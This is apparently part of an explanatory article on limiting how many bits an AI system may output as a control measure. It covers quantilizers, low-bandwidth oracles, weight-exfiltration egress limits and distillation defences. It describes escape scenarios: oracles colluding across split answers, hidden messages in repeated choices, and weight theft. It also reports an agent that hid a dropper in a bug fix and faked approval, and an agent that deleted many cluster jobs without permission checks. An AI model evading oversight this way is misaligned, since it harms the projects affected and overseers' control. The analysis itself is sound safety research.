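The bound also depends on r, which the firm has to know. Because r is an average over all the messages, it can be one in a billion only if every message is nearly harmless. With one bit, "yes" and "no" must each have at most a two-in-a-billion chance of causing the disaster. If even one of the 1,024 ten-bit messages would certainly cause it, r is at least 1/1,024 and the bound is at least 100%. A low cap is useful mainly because people can examine each of the few possible messages, and because a few bits cannot contain anything complicated.

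The limit is very weak at ordinary speeds. In Wentworth's video game, which takes 10,000 on–off inputs a second, a player can guarantee that every character dies simultaneously within an hour only if random inputs would cause this with a probability of at least 2^−36,000,000, or about one in 10^10,837,000. Random inputs meet that threshold if even one sequence of inputs is certain to kill every character, so the calculation rules out only what no sequence of inputs could reliably do. After three thousandths of a second, the limit no longer rules out guaranteeing an event that random inputs would cause with a probability of one in a billion.

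### Are quantilizers just short outputs?

In 2021 a contributor to an online alignment research forum argued that capping a system's output is practically the same as quantilizing it. A quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of the actions in a reference distribution. The contributor claimed that an optimiser restricted to n-bit strategies and a quantilizer with q = 2^−n perform equally well at any goal, give or take a fixed number of extra bits.

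This requires an encoding in which a few bits can stand for a long strategy. For example, a bit string might be a program that prints the strategy. An environment that contains computers can provide such an encoding by itself, because the agent can type a short program into a computer and connect whatever equipment the program needs. The encoding should also be prefix-free, meaning no valid program is the beginning of another. The reference distribution is a stream of coin tosses, which then starts with any particular n-bit program with probability 2^−n.

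The quantilizer does at least as well as the best strategy that n bits can specify. The reference distribution picks that strategy with probability at least 2^−n, and the quantilizer keeps only the best 2^−n of the probability. That strategy alone could fill this share, so everything the quantilizer keeps is at least as good. With other encodings, the quantilizer needs slightly more bits. For example, there are almost 2^(n+1) strings of up to n bits, so if the reference distribution picks evenly among them, the quantilizer needs one extra bit.

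The other half of the proof shows that the optimiser can match the quantilizer. A pseudo-random number generator produces a fixed list of strategies, sampled fairly from the reference distribution. About one in 2^n of them is in the best 2^−n fraction of that distribution. With n = 10, the chance that none of the first 21,504 is in that fraction is below one in a billion. The optimiser can therefore give the position of the first such strategy in 15 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and the instruction to carry out the strategy at that position. This strategy is a typical choice for the quantilizer, and whatever the optimiser picks is at least as good.

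Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which introduced quantilizers, had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and were generally not satisfied with the idea. The argument's conclusion is that quantilizers are therefore a failure too.

That conclusion doesn't follow when the reference distribution is a careful human. Suppose the system must approve or refuse a request to transfer all the clients' money to a stranger. Coin tosses approve half the time, so a one-bit optimiser whose goal favours theft can approve every time. The human approves one such request in a billion, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2 approves at most two in a billion. The quantilizer can also write a 1,000-token letter, because it starts from letters the human might write, whereas the one-bit optimiser can only answer yes or no.

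Both halves of the proof fail here. A strategy that takes n bits to write may be far rarer than 2^−n among the human's actions, so the quantilizer is not guaranteed to find it. And a receiver who cannot generate the list of human strategies cannot decode a position in it. If the optimiser had to send a model of the human first, a model with 30 billion parameters of 16 bits each would add a fixed 480 billion bits. The equivalence might still hold up to that constant, but it would be uninformative for outputs of ten or a thousand bits.

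The objection is much stronger when the reference distribution is close to random, like the coin in the stock trader comparison. A quantilizer over coin tosses is little better than a limit on how many bits the system may output.

### Oracles that give short answers

An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it would earn its highest reward by escaping, and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of allowed answers that contains no such output. The shortest list is "yes" and "no". For a longer list, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only messages shorter than that.

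For example, the list might contain 32 companies, which takes five bits, and the question might be whose shares will do best over the next week. The firm acts on the answer, waits a week and ranks the companies. The oracle's reward is

(32 − rank) / 31,

which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. Then the episode ends.

Even a five-bit answer can change what happens. If investors rush to buy whichever shares the oracle names, their buying makes the prediction true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

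Other questions have answers that are hard to check even afterwards, such as which research project is most likely to succeed. One proposal is to fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, and to base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turns out.

Suppose everyone is confident that messages of up to five bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. The firm could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would be within the limit, but the combined message might not be safe. If the firm can check the first half and settle its reward before starting the second oracle, the two have no opportunity to cooperate. If it can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both of them released. The same problem arises when a single oracle's reward depends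 on its answers to several questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that each reward depend on only one answer.

The 2^n bound doesn't depend on any assumptions about rewards, so n must include every bit the system ever sends. The next table shows how the bound grows as five-bit answers accumulate, if random answers to the whole series would cause the disaster with probability one in a billion.

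| Answers | Total bits | Largest probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 15 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 25 | 3.4% |
| 6 | 30 | no limit |

An office that asked 20 yes-or-no questions a day would reach 30 bits halfway through the second day. After that, its protection would come from how it rewards the oracle and checks the answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, has no cap on length. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer, so it can't gain any reward by manipulating its readers. This protection fails if training has given the oracle some goal other than its reward, whereas a cap on bits works the same way for any goal.

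### Keeping model weights inside

The most prominent practical use of output limits is to protect model weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Many are standard at other security-conscious organisations, but Anthropic considered its limit on egress bandwidth more unusual and experimental. Egress bandwidth is the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

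The limit relies on the size of the weights, since a thief has to either send them out slowly or cause a surge in traffic that security systems can detect and block. In its announcement, Anthropic called the controls preliminary but expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems. The work had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal networks.

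Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists egress limits first among ten notable controls and describes the weights as "multi-terabyte". Suppose they take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The rates in this table are illustrative, not Anthropic's.

| Outbound limit per second | Time to send the weights | Time to send 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 1 microsecond |
| 100 megabits | 1.9 days | 10 microseconds |
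| 1 megabit | 185 days | 1 millisecond |
| 10 kilobits | 51 years | 0.1 seconds |

An attacker who managed to compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need a quarter of the time.

As the last column shows, such limits restrict leakage because the weights are huge, but they don't restrict influence, because a harmful instruction can be tiny. A limit that delays the theft of the weights by half a century delays the output of a thousand-bit program by a tenth of a second.

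A company that sells access to its model also can't set the limit very low, because it has to send customers their answers. The office assistant's 199 million tokens a year come to at most 3.3 billion bits. An attacker who controlled every one of those tokens would need about 4,800 years to send out the weights through one assistant, but less than two days through a million. The replay checks in the previous section counter this by making it hard to hide data in ordinary responses.

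Anthropic's egress limits were still in place in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, lists them among the ten controls in that report. The report's public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders cannot judge how tight the limits are. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new methods remain out of scope, and Anthropic says no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop them.

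A stricter option is an air gap, keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that this might eventually be necessary, but in May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small trial of isolated networks with a few "green lines" for limited remote connections. In an update on October 19, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but had not focused on matching physical security. In the near future, it plans to deploy systems that run its models in isolated environments. An isolated system would still need some channel to send answers to users.

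Developers also shorten outputs to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's responses. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on high-risk tasks. Anthropic shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. For Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens and paraphrases the passages of 50 to 500 tokens between tool calls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company tested these defences by training models on the resulting transcripts. The gains from distillation fell clearly on coding and cyberattack tests, while results in biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defences are not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to get round them.

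### Useful work needs many bits and harm may need few

A tight cap excludes most of what people want from an assistant. *Contest*, an announcement offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, acknowledges that users of a low-bandwidth oracle can't ask whatever they like or have long discussions to clarify terms. Even perfect compression would not help much with longer work. A 1,000-token letter as unpredictable as human fiction would still take about 3,700 bits, over a hundred times the number at which a one-in-a-billion limit disappears.

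Harm can take far less output when most of what causes it comes from outside the system. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix that hid a dropper (a small program that installs a larger one), then used a second account to fake approval for the change. The larger program can come from another server, so the agent doesn't have to output it. In this way the dropper is much like the few lines of code in the objection to Wentworth's theorem.

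A short output can also cause widespread damage by accident. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes an agent that ran without permission checks and deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs. A command that deletes everyone's jobs may be no longer than one that deletes a single user's.

Amplification of this kind is consistent with the 2^n bound, because it increases r, the chance that a random message would do the same harm. If the assistant's "yes" triggers an automatic payment, a coin toss would trigger it half the time, and one bit is enough to guarantee it. A firm that lets a short answer trigger more automatic actions therefore weakens the cap without changing the number of bits.

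People can also amplify the effect of a short message. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles as strictly safer than AIs that can act freely, but warns that the people who use an oracle remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may come to depend on it. Staff who have followed 200 good answers in a row will probably follow the next one without checking it.

### Capping bits or capping divergence

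A cap on the number of bits the system may output is a max-divergence budget measured from random bits. The same budget measured from the human demonstrator protects in a very different way, as this comparison for 20 bits shows.

| | Output of 20 bits | Max-divergence of 20 bits from the human |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a 1,000-token letter | impossible | possible |
| Approving a theft that the human would approve once in a billion times | possible every time | at most 0.1% of the time |
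| Something the human would never do | possible if 20 bits suffice | impossible |
| What the designer must know | every channel out of the system | the human's probabilities after every history |
| How to enforce it | count the bits | control how the system chooses its actions |

The cap on divergence is better in the first three rows. The cap on raw bits is better in the last two, because a firm can count bits but can only estimate a human's probabilities with a model that may be wrong. A cap on raw bits is enough for a yes-or-no question where both answers are safe, but one loose enough to let the system write letters or run an office gives almost no protection.

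A designer can combine the two. Suppose a trusted model of the human writes 16 drafts of a letter, using random numbers that the untrusted assistant does not control. The assistant then picks one for the firm by sending four bits. The firm gets a full-length letter, and, as with best-of-16 sampling, no letter becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was under the trusted model. The second half of the forum argument works here because the receiver already has the list that the four bits refer to.

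Any fault in the trusted model can therefore become up to 16 times as common, so the firm still needs a good model of the human. The bits also still accumulate, reaching 10,000 over 2,500 letters. An accomplice who could see all the drafts could read a message of that length from the assistant's choices.
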